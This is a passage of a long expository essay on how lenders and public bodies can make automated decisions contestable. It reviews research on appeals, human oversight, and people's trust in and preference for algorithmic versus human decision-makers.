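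People won't appeal if they don't know they can, so the refusal notice should explain how to object and by what date. Platforms have often failed to do this. In a 2018 study by Sarah Myers West, social media users whose content had been moderated complained that they had no clear instructions for lodging an appeal, as Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020) recount in *Fair and Responsible AI*.

The applicant then has to state her grounds. Many people do not know what to write or what would persuade a reviewer. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a remedy called scaffolding, in which a form shows people what reviewers will consider. A lender's form could ask which figure is wrong and what has changed since the application. It should also leave room for anything else she wants to say.

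An appeal may also accept new evidence, such as a letter from the applicant's employer confirming next month's pay rise. An appeal that accepts no new evidence can still catch a misread figure, but it can't fill a gap in the original application.

The reviewer needs the file, the new evidence and the authority to reverse the refusal. Scoring software normally gives the same score for the same inputs, so rerunning it without new information isn't a review. Lyons and colleagues, citing Leventhal, write that people see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it.

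The lender's answer should respond to what the applicant wrote. Some users in Myers West's study never got a reply, and Atreja and colleagues quote a description of platform appeals as "speaking into a void". A lender can check its answers by removing the names from a sample and asking staff to match each answer to its appeal. If they can't, the lender is sending form letters.

If she wins, the lender still has to correct the decision. It should offer the loan on the terms she would have had without the error, fix the record so the error doesn't count against her again, and tell any credit agency that supplied the wrong figure. A reversal does her little good if someone else has bought the property by then, so the lender should measure how long people wait for the correction as well as for the answer.

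### Objecting to the facts, the rule or the machine

The applicant might say that the lender got her income wrong. She might accept every figure but object to the rule, for example because it uses gender as a factor. Or she might say that software should not decide who gets a home loan at all.

An appeal can dispute the facts of a case or the policy applied to it. *Contestability For Content Moderation* by Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describes how Facebook suspended the account of a man called Lance Brown Eyes when its policy required people to use their real names. Proof of his name would settle a dispute about the facts. Someone who used a different name to hide from a violent former partner would have broken the rule, so they would have to challenge the policy.

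People often want to challenge the rule behind a decision. In a preliminary study for *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 58 people read about a refused home loan. When asked what they would contest, 28 named the factors or the weight each carried, and 10 named the use of AI. One thought employment should have counted for more, and another objected to gender being a factor. A reviewer who only checks the applicant's figures can't address either complaint.

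Each objection also calls for different information. An applicant disputing a fact needs to see the data the lender used, while one disputing the rule needs to know why the lender chose it. Explanations of individual results don't cover such choices. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that organisations should explain them, for instance by saying why they trained a system on one source of data and what harm that might do.

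If an applicant objects to software deciding their case, the lender can easily have a person decide it instead, but its management or a regulator would have to decide whether the lender should use software at all.

If a lender sends every appeal to staff who can only check figures, some applicants will get answers that don't address their objections. For example, staff may tell an applicant who says that gender should not count that the lender recorded her gender correctly. The lender can check for this problem by sorting its appeals by type and seeing whether any objection to the rule has ever led to a change.

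### Kim's loan

The main experiment by Yurrita and colleagues is one of the few to vary explanation, human oversight and appeal together. Its 267 participants each read about Kim, who applied for a loan online, gave the bank ten pieces of information and received a refusal by email a few hours later. The researchers varied four features at random:

- Kim wanted the loan for a house or for a holiday.
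- The bank gave no explanation, or it gave the weight of each piece of information and three changes that would each have led to approval, such as asking for 5% less.
- Software decided every case, or a member of staff made the final decision whenever the software had low confidence in its result.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and add information for the same system to reconsider, or could ask for a person to make a new decision from the original information.

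Participants rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged four ratings for informational fairness and seven for procedural fairness. They did not measure trust.

They reported the size of each effect as a partial eta squared, which is calculated like this:

partial eta squared = variation due to the feature ÷ (variation due to the feature + unexplained variation)

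Appeals had an effect size of 0.14 on ratings of procedural fairness, which is large by the usual convention. This means that 14% of the variation left after accounting for the other features was associated with whether and how Kim could appeal. The other 86% came from differences between participants that the experiment did not explain.

Explanations had an effect of 0.22 on informational fairness. The effect of appeals was measured on a different rating, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that explanations are more useful. Participants also rated overall fairness, which was more closely associated with procedural fairness (a coefficient of 0.87) than with informational fairness (0.27). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a lender should not drop appeals just because its letters are rated well.

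The appeal raised procedural fairness about as much without an explanation as with one. A lawyer would expect it to help more with an explanation, since the EU's Court of Justice requires explanations precisely so that people can contest decisions. But nobody in the experiment had to write Kim's appeal, and someone writing one would soon notice if they hadn't been told the reasons for the decision. The experiment also had only about eleven people in each of its 24 combinations of features, so it was better at detecting the effect of one feature than how two work together.

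Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness (p = 0.95). A Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect over some effect by about seven to one. If anything, participants thought the process with oversight was slightly less consistent and more open to bias. Yet 75 of the 267 participants wrote that they wanted more human involvement, including some who had read that staff oversaw the system.

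The wording may explain this. Participants read that a staff member would decide if the software was unsure, but they weren't told whether it had been unsure about Kim. As far as they knew, no person had looked at the application. The result is therefore good evidence that people give little credit for human review of only the doubtful cases, but weaker evidence about how they would view a person reviewing every application.

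The result for appeals also has a weakness, because some of the rise in procedural fairness shows only that participants had read the text. One of the seven questions about procedural fairness was whether Kim could have the decision corrected (correctability), and appeals had by far their largest effect on this question, with a partial eta squared of 0.46. Participants who had just read that Kim could appeal were bound to agree more, whatever they thought of the appeal.

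### A right to appeal without a sense of being heard

Two of the other questions were whether Kim had a voice in the process and whether Kim had influence over the outcome. The table gives the average ratings.

| Kim's options | Voice | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| The same system reconsiders, with new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| A person decides again, with the original information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

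An appeal raised perceived voice by 1.03 or 1.19 points, a large increase on a scale from −3 to 3. But the averages stayed below zero, so participants still tended to disagree that Kim had a voice, even though they thought a bank with an appeal was fairer.

One possible reason is that an appeal comes after the decision. In the goal-setting experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people who spoke after the decision felt they had less control than those who spoke before it. Another possible reason is that participants knew Kim had appealed but never learned what Kim wrote or how the bank replied, so they may not have felt that Kim was heard.

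Only the first kind of appeal let Kim add anything, so it should have scored higher on voice than the second if participants took the question literally. Instead it scored slightly lower, though the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Perhaps participants felt that Kim could have a voice only if a person was involved, or gave similar answers to every question about a process they liked. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, which is another reason for caution.

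Participants' suggestions fit the low scores. Forty-seven wanted people in Kim's position to be able to talk to someone at the bank, and one wrote that applicants who narrowly miss the limit should be able to renegotiate. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that organisations might do better to let people challenge decisions through a dialogue rather than just an appeal process. Their experiment did not include such a dialogue, so this remains a reasonable guess.

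### Appeals that changed nothing

An earlier experiment was more discouraging. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of these appeals made people find the decisions fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

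This experiment bears more directly on trust than the study by Yurrita and colleagues, because it measured perceived trustworthiness and theirs did not. A right to appeal did not raise trust in this experiment, and anyone who argues that it does has to explain why.

The most likely explanation is that the appeals failed. Atreja and colleagues point out that the cases in the earlier experiment were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the unfavourable result. Kim's appeal was still undecided when participants rated the bank, so they were not reacting to a failed appeal. If this is the main difference, a lender may seem fairer when it announces an appeal process but lose that advantage as people appeal and fail.

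Participants in the earlier experiment also wrote appeals, whereas Kim's readers only read about them. In their appeals, many defended their behaviour, gave context or questioned the platform's policies, and many asked for a person to look at the case. Someone who makes an argument and sees no sign of it in the result has reason to feel ignored, as in the frustration effect. Reading about an appeal can't produce that feeling as strongly.

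The measures differed as well. Yurrita and colleagues asked directly whether the decision could be corrected, so an appeal was certain to raise at least part of their score. Their comparison group also read that Kim could not request a review because the bank wanted to decide quickly. This may have annoyed people who would not otherwise have thought about appeals, making the effect look larger than it would be for an ordinary lender that never mentions appeals.

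Finally, the organisations were different. Kim's bank had no name or history, whereas participants may already have had firm opinions about Facebook that one on-screen form was unlikely to change.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by letting everyone write the same kind of appeal and varying only the response: no reply, a refusal without reasons, a refusal that answers their points, or a reversal. If trust rose only after a reversal, people would be responding to winning. If it also rose after a refusal that answered their points, the exchange itself would be contributing to trust.

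Vaccaro's doctoral dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), reports that people were more satisfied when they had settings that claimed to control what they saw on social media, whether or not the settings worked. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a setting works. Ineffective settings may have pleased people when ineffective appeals did not because it is hard to tell whether a setting has changed a news feed, but obvious when an appeal has failed.

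### Control over the result and the choice of review

When people appeal, they ask someone else to change the decision. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural justice in algorithmic fairness*, studied a stronger kind of control, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group and they could then adjust the division together. According to Lyons and colleagues, this control made people see the outcome as fairer. The study again measured fairness, not trust.

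The result is hard to apply to a loan. Members of a group who are sharing things out can look for a division that suits everyone, and each can see what the others would lose. A bank can't let applicants decide their own outcome. It can give them limited control, for example by letting them choose a smaller loan, a shorter term or a co-applicant before it closes the case. But this is a form of recourse and doesn't let them contest the original refusal.

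In 2022, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues studied which kinds of review people prefer. Yurrita and colleagues report that each participant compared several appeal processes and gave the highest fairness rating to the one that accepted new information, because it gave the person affected a voice. When participants had to trade one feature against another, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out.

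These preferences conflict with Kim's case, where an appeal with new information did no better than one without. The studies' designs may explain the difference. People who see several processes side by side notice that one of them accepts new evidence, while people who read Kim's case saw only one process each. Yurrita and colleagues also changed the reviewer along with the evidence, sending the appeal with new information back to the same system and the appeal without it to a person. If people value both new evidence and a human reviewer, the two benefits could have cancelled out. Neither study gives lenders a reason not to offer both.

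Kim's readers rated the human review as more ethical, so people in the 2022 study may still have cared about having a person involved, even though they gave the reviewer lower priority. Perhaps they would rather have software reconsider their evidence this week than have a person reread the old file in three months.

### The errors that appeals miss

Appeals can only correct the decisions that people contest. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 applicants. If 100 of them appeal and 80 succeed, 420 people remain wrongly refused, including 20 who lost their appeals and 400 who never appealed.

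The table compares two ways of improving this invented system.

| | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 80 | 420 |
| Reviewers recognise every error | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Twice as many wrongly refused people appeal | 200 | 160 | 340 |

Perfect reviewers would correct only 20 more errors, while doubling the number of wrongly refused people who appeal would correct 80 more, even with the original reviewers. A lender with a low appeal rate should therefore spend its money first on telling people they can appeal and making it easier to do so.

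The lender's statistics can hide the problem. Suppose 380 people who were correctly refused also appeal and lose. The lender then receives 480 appeals and grants 80, or about 17%. It might report that 83% of contested decisions were right, or that it reversed fewer than 1% of its refusals. Both statements would be misleading, because reviewers wrongly upheld 20 of the contested refusals and 5% of all refusals were wrong.

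The lender can estimate how many errors it is missing by having reviewers examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. In this example, 400 of the 9,520 uncontested refusals are wrong. A sample of 500 would contain about 21 errors, and reviewers who recognise 80% of errors would find about 17. Finding no errors in such a sample is much better evidence of accuracy than receiving few appeals.

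Appeals can also raise trust more than they improve decisions. In these figures, an appeal helps only 80 of the 10,000 people, but all 10,000 might think better of a lender that offers one, as Kim's readers did.

### People who do not appeal

Some people don't appeal because they think the refusal was right. Others don't know that they can, expect to lose, don't have the documents or can't write well in the lender's language. People who already distrust the lender have little reason to put more work into persuading it, so a right to appeal may do least to restore their trust.

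How easy it is to appeal affects who does. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who work in content moderation, many more people appeal if they can do it with a single click, even when they are unlikely to succeed. A more complex process filters out people for whom the possible gain isn't worth the effort. This doesn't reliably filter out weak appeals, because whether people finish a long form can depend on how much free time they have. An applicant who works two jobs may give up even if the refusal was wrong.

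Atreja and colleagues tested a longer appeal process in a four-month field experiment on Reddit, in a community of more than 29 million users where volunteer moderators had banned people for breaking the rules. The researchers randomly assigned those who appealed to the usual process, which only required a message, or to one that first asked them about their behaviour and the community's rules. About 70% of the second group abandoned their appeals, including 91% of those who had used abusive language. Moderators still granted roughly as many appeals in that group as in the first.

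This is good evidence that extra questions can save reviewers a lot of work without reducing the number of successful appeals. But the extra effort may have driven away some people with good cases while the extra answers helped others win, leaving the total unchanged. Reddit's moderators also looked for signs that people had thought about what they did, so they probably granted some appeals out of forgiveness. A person the lender wrongly refused has nothing to apologise for, and may be angry enough to write rudely.

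In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Are (2025) interviewed people who had lost accounts on Instagram and TikTok. Users found the platforms' automated appeals opaque and unjust, and transgender people and sex workers had particular trouble recovering their accounts through them. Interviews can reveal these obstacles, but they can't show how much less often each group appeals or succeeds.

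In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues argue that research on contesting algorithms no longer reflects how people contest decisions about public services in practice. Many applicants rely on intermediaries, such as advisers who help them deal with an agency. *Contestability on the Margins*, from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, suggests that a system should ask applicants whether they want someone to contact them, instead of only printing a telephone number. It also recommends giving intermediaries more money to reach people and having systems request missing information before refusing anyone, which would make some appeals unnecessary.

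A lender can find out why refused applicants did not appeal by calling a random sample of them and asking. If most say they accepted the reasons, a low appeal rate is nothing to worry about. If most say they never saw the notice or assumed nobody would read an appeal, the process mainly serves confident people.

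## Adding a human overseer or reviewer

Some participants in the study of Kim's loan wanted more human involvement, and some wanted applicants to be able to talk to someone at the bank. These requests are different, because a loan officer could read every application without speaking to any applicant, and a chatbot could discuss a refusal with an applicant without involving staff.

Chen and colleagues' bail experiment allows a rough comparison between having a human decide and having a hearing. Participants thought a judge who held no hearing was somewhat fairer than an algorithm that held one.

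### Deciding, checking and reviewing

A bank can involve its staff in three ways. A deciding officer sees the software's score, weighs it with the rest of the file and makes the decision. A checker approves or changes what the software has decided or drafted. A reviewer steps in only when someone complains, and is often the only employee the applicant can talk to.

A person's job title may not show their actual role in a decision. The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024) reports that some Chinese courts use a platform called Phoenix, which drafts judgments for judges to review and sign and has handled more than 15,000 cases. The judge formally decides each case, but a judge who signs most drafts unchanged is in practice checking the platform's decisions.

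The law professor Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the dispute is about when a person gets involved, since people choose the data and design behind every automated decision.

### Four degrees of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate three uses of prediction by public bodies. The police predicted where violent crime would occur, a school predicted which applicants would graduate, and an immigration office predicted where refugees would find work. Each participant read about all three uses with the same one of four procedures:

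- An official or board analysed the case and decided without a computer.
- People decided with the help of a computer's prediction, but always did their own analysis too.
- People had the final say but usually relied on the prediction, and only sometimes did their own analysis.
- The computer decided, and nobody could override it.

The table gives the average ratings of procedural fairness, from 1 to 7. The researchers did not measure trust.

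| Procedure | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Computer, with human analysis every time | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Computer, with occasional human analysis | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Computer alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Participants rated a human with a computer above a human alone, provided that the human analysed every case, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. In policing, participants thought an officer alone was no fairer than a computer alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this may reflect a loss of trust in American police. They also cite an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. Adding a person probably reassures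 people only if they trust that kind of person.

Beliefs about accuracy partly explained why the top-rated procedure scored higher than the others. They did not explain why the computer alone scored lowest, since participants thought it was about as accurate as a human alone. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that such beliefs accounted for 29% of the human-AI fairness gap. Both results depend on the assumptions of mediation analysis, so neither is conclusive.

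People rated decisions with occasional human analysis about as fair overall as decisions made by a human alone, though less fair in school admissions. A public body could therefore let software settle most cases and lose little perceived fairness, even though the arrangement does not protect people whose files nobody opens. Occasional analysis also scored 0.20 points higher than full automation, whereas the study of Kim's loan found no benefit from having staff decide the doubtful cases. That study was much smaller and could easily have missed an effect of this size.

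### A civil servant who makes the final decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a much larger effect. They based their study on a system that Amsterdam had planned, but never deployed, for detecting illegal holiday rentals. After interviewing 21 people who let out property, they ran an experiment with 223 participants, each of whom read one of eight versions of such a scheme. The versions combined three features:

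- The decision-maker's profile: either a civil servant evaluated the software's output and decided whether to send the owner a warning, or the software's output triggered the warning directly.
- The type of model: the software either estimated the probability of an illegal rental or checked the property against set conditions.
- The source of the data: the software used either public records or footage from doorbell and street cameras.

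Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' account of trustworthiness. These ratings come closer to measuring trust than most experiments on oversight do, but they don't measure what people would risk.

Only the decision-maker's profile clearly changed these ratings. It accounted for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 18% in benevolence and 24% in integrity, and participants rated the civil servant higher on all three. The researchers had not planned the integrity comparison, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. They had expected the model type and the data source to affect perceived integrity, but neither did so by itself. The two may have mattered in combination (p = 0.04), but this result fell well short of the 0.007 threshold for the main tests.

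Perceived fairness was also 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. Earlier studies had not found an effect, and Yurrita and colleagues suggest this one did because the human made the decision rather than supervising software that made it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results support this, since having a human analyse every case scored 0.36 points higher than having a human analyse some. So does Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's finding that job seekers cared roughly twice as much about a human making the final decision as about having the option of a human evaluation.

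The civil servant in the experiment never spoke to the property owner, so conversation can't explain the higher ratings. Even with the civil servant involved, participants tended to doubt that the decision-maker cared about the people affected. Perceived benevolence averaged −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 without the civil servant.

In interviews, six of the 21 property owners thought software could not take account of their circumstances or let them argue their case. Another said they would "want to talk to someone that can understand what I'm afraid of". Perhaps a human can seem competent and principled without talking to people, but has to talk to them to seem caring. Yurrita and colleagues offer other explanations, such as that people can't switch to another public authority. No version of the scheme included a conversation, so the study couldn't test whether talking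 to people makes a human seem more caring.

Perceived benevolence had no detectable link to fairness ratings once the researchers accounted for ability and integrity. If conversation mainly affects perceived benevolence, a study that measures only fairness could miss conversation's contribution to trust.

### Simple and complex decisions

People's preference for a human over software can depend on how complex the decision is. In *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, Nagtegaal (2021) asked 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees to rate the procedural fairness of decisions managers might make about staff. They rated an algorithm as fairer than a manager for simple decisions. For complex decisions, they rated a manager, with or without an algorithm's help, as fairer than an algorithm alone.

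Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale* distinguishes simple decisions, such as setting a daily allowance, from complex ones, such as appraising someone's performance. Employees saw managers as subjective and biased in simple decisions but valued their emotional intelligence in complex ones. This suggests that a lender gains little by having staff redo arithmetic and more by having them judge circumstances that are hard to quantify.

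Nagtegaal also found that giving the manager an algorithm could raise ratings for complex decisions. Yurrita and colleagues point out that this happened only when participants compared the arrangements side by side. Someone applying for a loan normally sees only one procedure, so an organisation should not count on this benefit.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

All these experiments measured how people perceive oversight, which can be less effective than it looks. Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that human overseers cannot do what the policies expect. They often defer to software when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

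Green's larger objection is that human oversight policies create a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person overseeing it, and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. People subject to the system's decisions may then trust it more without better reason to.

Overseers' working conditions are part of the problem. Green noted, when discussing how Google bans Gmail accounts, that the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Someone with hundreds of files to clear has a strong incentive to agree with the software, because agreeing is quicker.

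The usual reply is that oversight fails when organisations do it badly, and that overseers need training, the authority to reverse a decision, and enough time to disagree. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will similarly require organisations to give the overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training and authority.

Yurrita and colleagues support this reply and recommend designs that make officials think before they agree. One such design, a cognitive forcing function, might require an official to record her own judgement before she sees the software's. They also suggest giving her several pieces of information to weigh instead of a single recommended outcome.

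Their 2025 experiment is good evidence that people think better of a decision-maker when a human has real authority. But its civil servant was fictional and had no mistakes to catch, so it can't show that authority, training or time makes oversight more accurate. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to public review. This seems a fair way to treat the reply, which may be true only of some offices.

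A plan in Nevada shows how efficiency can weaken human review. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state wanted software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. An official called a referee would sign the draft if she agreed with it. If she disagreed, she would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it also makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing.

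### The debate over a right to a human decision

Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He argues that software will often make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do. He cites an estimate that using software instead of judges to decide whom to release could cut repeat offending among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%.

Huq also does not think that dignity is a reason to prefer human decision-makers. A hurried official may judge someone's failings in public or dislike her, whereas software is impersonal. If people still want to talk to a human, he thinks this may be little more than "an aesthetic preference" that the next generation may not share.

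The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor's. She is an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that her case is troubling but argues that it is little evidence of what would happen if everyone could demand a human review. Some people who deserve to win would not ask for one, some who deserve to lose would ask and succeed, and reviewers would add mistakes of their own.

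This could happen at the lender in the previous section. In this invented example, its software refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. An employee rereads every file and corrects 400 of the 500 mistakes, but she also reverses 5% of the 9,500 correct refusals, or 475 people. Total mistakes rise from 500 to 575, while wrongful refusals fall from 500 to 100. Whether she has made things worse depends on how much harm a bad loan does compared with a wrongful refusal, and the lender and its applicants may well disagree about that.

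Huq cites evidence that human corrections often reduce accuracy. Studies found that probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending worse. He also treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court in 2005 allowed judges to depart from them, differences in sentencing between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

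These examples mostly involve officials adjusting a result on their own judgement, so they are weaker evidence against having a reviewer correct a result when a payslip proves that the software used the wrong income. Huq's argument also assumes reasonably good software. In Robodebt, averaged income alone could not prove a debt, so reviewers were very unlikely to do worse than the software. Huq would reply that the remedy for such failures is a better machine, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead of a right to a human one.

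In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese agrees with Huq and cites eBay's fully automated dispute resolution system. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than customers who never have a dispute. This suggests that people can keep dealing with an organisation after software has judged their case, though frequent customers are also more likely to have had a dispute.

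The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that even if AI made better decisions, it might not be able to justify them or answer for them. He also values the reciprocity and solidarity that are possible when one human judges another. His paper *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024) opens with a passage in which Plato prefers a doctor who persuades the patient to cooperate to one who simply treats him. But both doctors are human, so the passage supports talking to people more than it supports having humans decide.

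Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that machines aren't necessarily better just because humans are so flawed, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Cox (2026) finds weaknesses in both humans and machines. Human judges can't give the kind of explanation that people demand of machines, so the need for explanations isn't a reason to prefer them. But building a machine usually means fixing its objectives in advance, which is a problem when people are unsure what they should be.

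In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq that this right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, but he wants more human involvement. He would add it before the software decides, after it decides, and above the level of individual cases, together with other legal means of contesting decisions.

Even if Huq is right that wanting a human is only a preference, an organisation that ignores it may still lose people's trust.

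### Signs of empty oversight

The simplest sign of whether overseers are really checking decisions is how often they change them. A low rate can also mean that the software is accurate, so the organisation needs an independent estimate of the error rate. Suppose a careful audit finds that 5% of refusals are wrong, while overseers reverse only 0.2% of all refusals. Even if every reversal is justified, they are catching only one mistake in 25.

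Overseers who change many decisions may be reversing correct ones, so a high rate of changes doesn't prove good oversight either. An organisation can check for this by mixing test files with known answers into the overseers' normal work, including some that the software got right. It should also compare reversals across groups. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment on bail in which people who departed from an algorithm's advice tended to disadvantage Black defendants and favour white ones.

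The time overseers spend on each case is another sign of whether they examine it. An hour of speech produces a transcript of roughly 9,000 words, which takes most people more than half an hour to read. A Nevada referee who signed a ruling on an hour-long hearing after five minutes could not have read the transcript. Average review times can hide rushed reviews, since a few long reviews can offset hundreds that last only seconds. If reviews that end in agreement with the software are much shorter than the rest, overseers may be accepting its answer without examining the case.

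An organisation can also look at what happens to staff who disagree with the automated decision. If only disagreement requires a written explanation, or if reversals count against someone's targets, staff will learn to agree. Asking for a short reason whether they agree or disagree removes some of that pressure. A manager can then pick a refusal that an overseer approved that morning and ask her the reason for it. If she can only repeat the score, she probably didn't consider the case herself, and she would have little to tell the applicant either.

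## Showing that the decisions are accurate and impartial

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, on the assumption that people don't need a human decision-maker if the software is good enough. They may not need a conversation either. People board aircraft without meeting the mechanics, act on blood tests from laboratories they couldn't name, and pay through networks whose operators they never speak to. If reliability is enough to earn trust in those cases, a lender might do better to spend money on a more accurate score than on hearings and appeals.

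### Trust in systems

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann set out the best-known theory behind this argument in a 1968 book, which appeared in English as part of *Trust and Power* (1979). He thought modern societies were too complex for people to trust only those they know. Someone who accepts a banknote trusts that money works, because it has worked before and everyone else relies on it. She also assumes that experts are checking the system, although she cannot check the experts. She does not need to trust the person handing her the note, or anyone at the central bank.

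In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens agreed that people trust systems, but argued that they renew this trust at "access points", such as a doctor's office or an aircraft cabin, where they meet a system's representatives. He thought a cabin crew's relaxed manner probably reassures passengers as much as statistics about the safety of flying. But a bad encounter at an access point may turn someone against the whole system.

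The everyday examples fit Giddens better than they first seem to. Patients usually get laboratory results through a doctor, and customers can usually call their bank about a missing card payment. These contacts are available even if people go years without needing them.

The examples are also poor models for a loan refusal. An aircraft makes no decision about its passengers, and the crew want to land safely as much as they do. A lender and an applicant have partly opposed interests, and an accurate score mainly protects the lender's money. Accuracy is evidence of ability but hardly of benevolence, which are two of the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' account of trustworthiness. Passengers know within hours whether a flight was safe, whereas a refused applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so her own experience can't build trust in the score the way using money builds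 trust in money.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

In early experiments on when people take advice from accurate software, published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done based on their application files. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw its mistakes. All participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model err were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

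A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, they then see any error as a sign that the system is fundamentally inadequate, but blame a human's error on circumstances.

In 2018, the same three researchers found that people would use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, so people seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had.

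Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite of aversion in 2019. They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This effect, known as algorithm appreciation, was weaker among experts and when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own. It is compatible with the 2015 findings, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

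Later reviews have mostly tried to establish when each reaction occurs. This depends on factors such as how subjective the task seems, whether people have seen errors, and how much expertise they have. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which summarises this work, concludes that resistance to AI advice is "neither universal nor stable". Some of the resistance may be caution. In two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people generally took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human, and seemed to need more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing with it.

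These participants were using an algorithm's advice, not being subjected to its decisions. They could ignore the advice, and in the forecasting experiments they earned more if it was accurate, so a better algorithm benefited them. A loan applicant can't override her score, and its accuracy helps her only if an accurate lender would approve her. If she is likely to default, she has a better chance of getting the loan from a careless lender.

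### Impartial but not preferred

When people imagine a decision about themselves, they seem to see software as more impartial than a human but still prefer the human. In *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a human resources manager made the decision and one where an AI did. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to 10 (the AI is), but 76.7% preferred the human.

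Participants also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Some people may want to talk to the decision-maker because they hope for favourable treatment, which would weaken the case for dialogue as a matter of fairness.

In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an AI that ignored traits such as gender and age and a human with known preferences about those traits. The choices covered hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans.

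| What participants knew about the human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It favoured them | 63% | 37% |
| It could go either way | 37% | 63% |
| It went against them | 19% | 81% |

The middle row is the best evidence that people value impartiality for reasons beyond their own advantage, though respondents may only have been avoiding a risk. The question encouraged self-interest by asking which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job or loan.

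In the third experiment, most people still chose a human over an AI, even when they had reason to expect prejudice. The 318 participants imagined being a retail manager who was applying for a new post and was either respected or looked down on by others in the profession. Only 19.3% of the respected group chose an interview and decision by an AI, compared with 41.4% of the other group. However, participants were not told that their particular interviewer was prejudiced, and some may have hoped to win the interviewer over in person.

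These experiments measured people's choices, not their trust. They suggest that a lender will gain little by telling applicants that its software is impartial, since many already believe this. Telling applicants that its staff are biased might persuade more of them to choose the software, but this would work just as well if the software were biased too. Claudy and colleagues told participants that the AI ignored demographic traits, but a real lender would have to prove it.

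### The same mistakes under two labels

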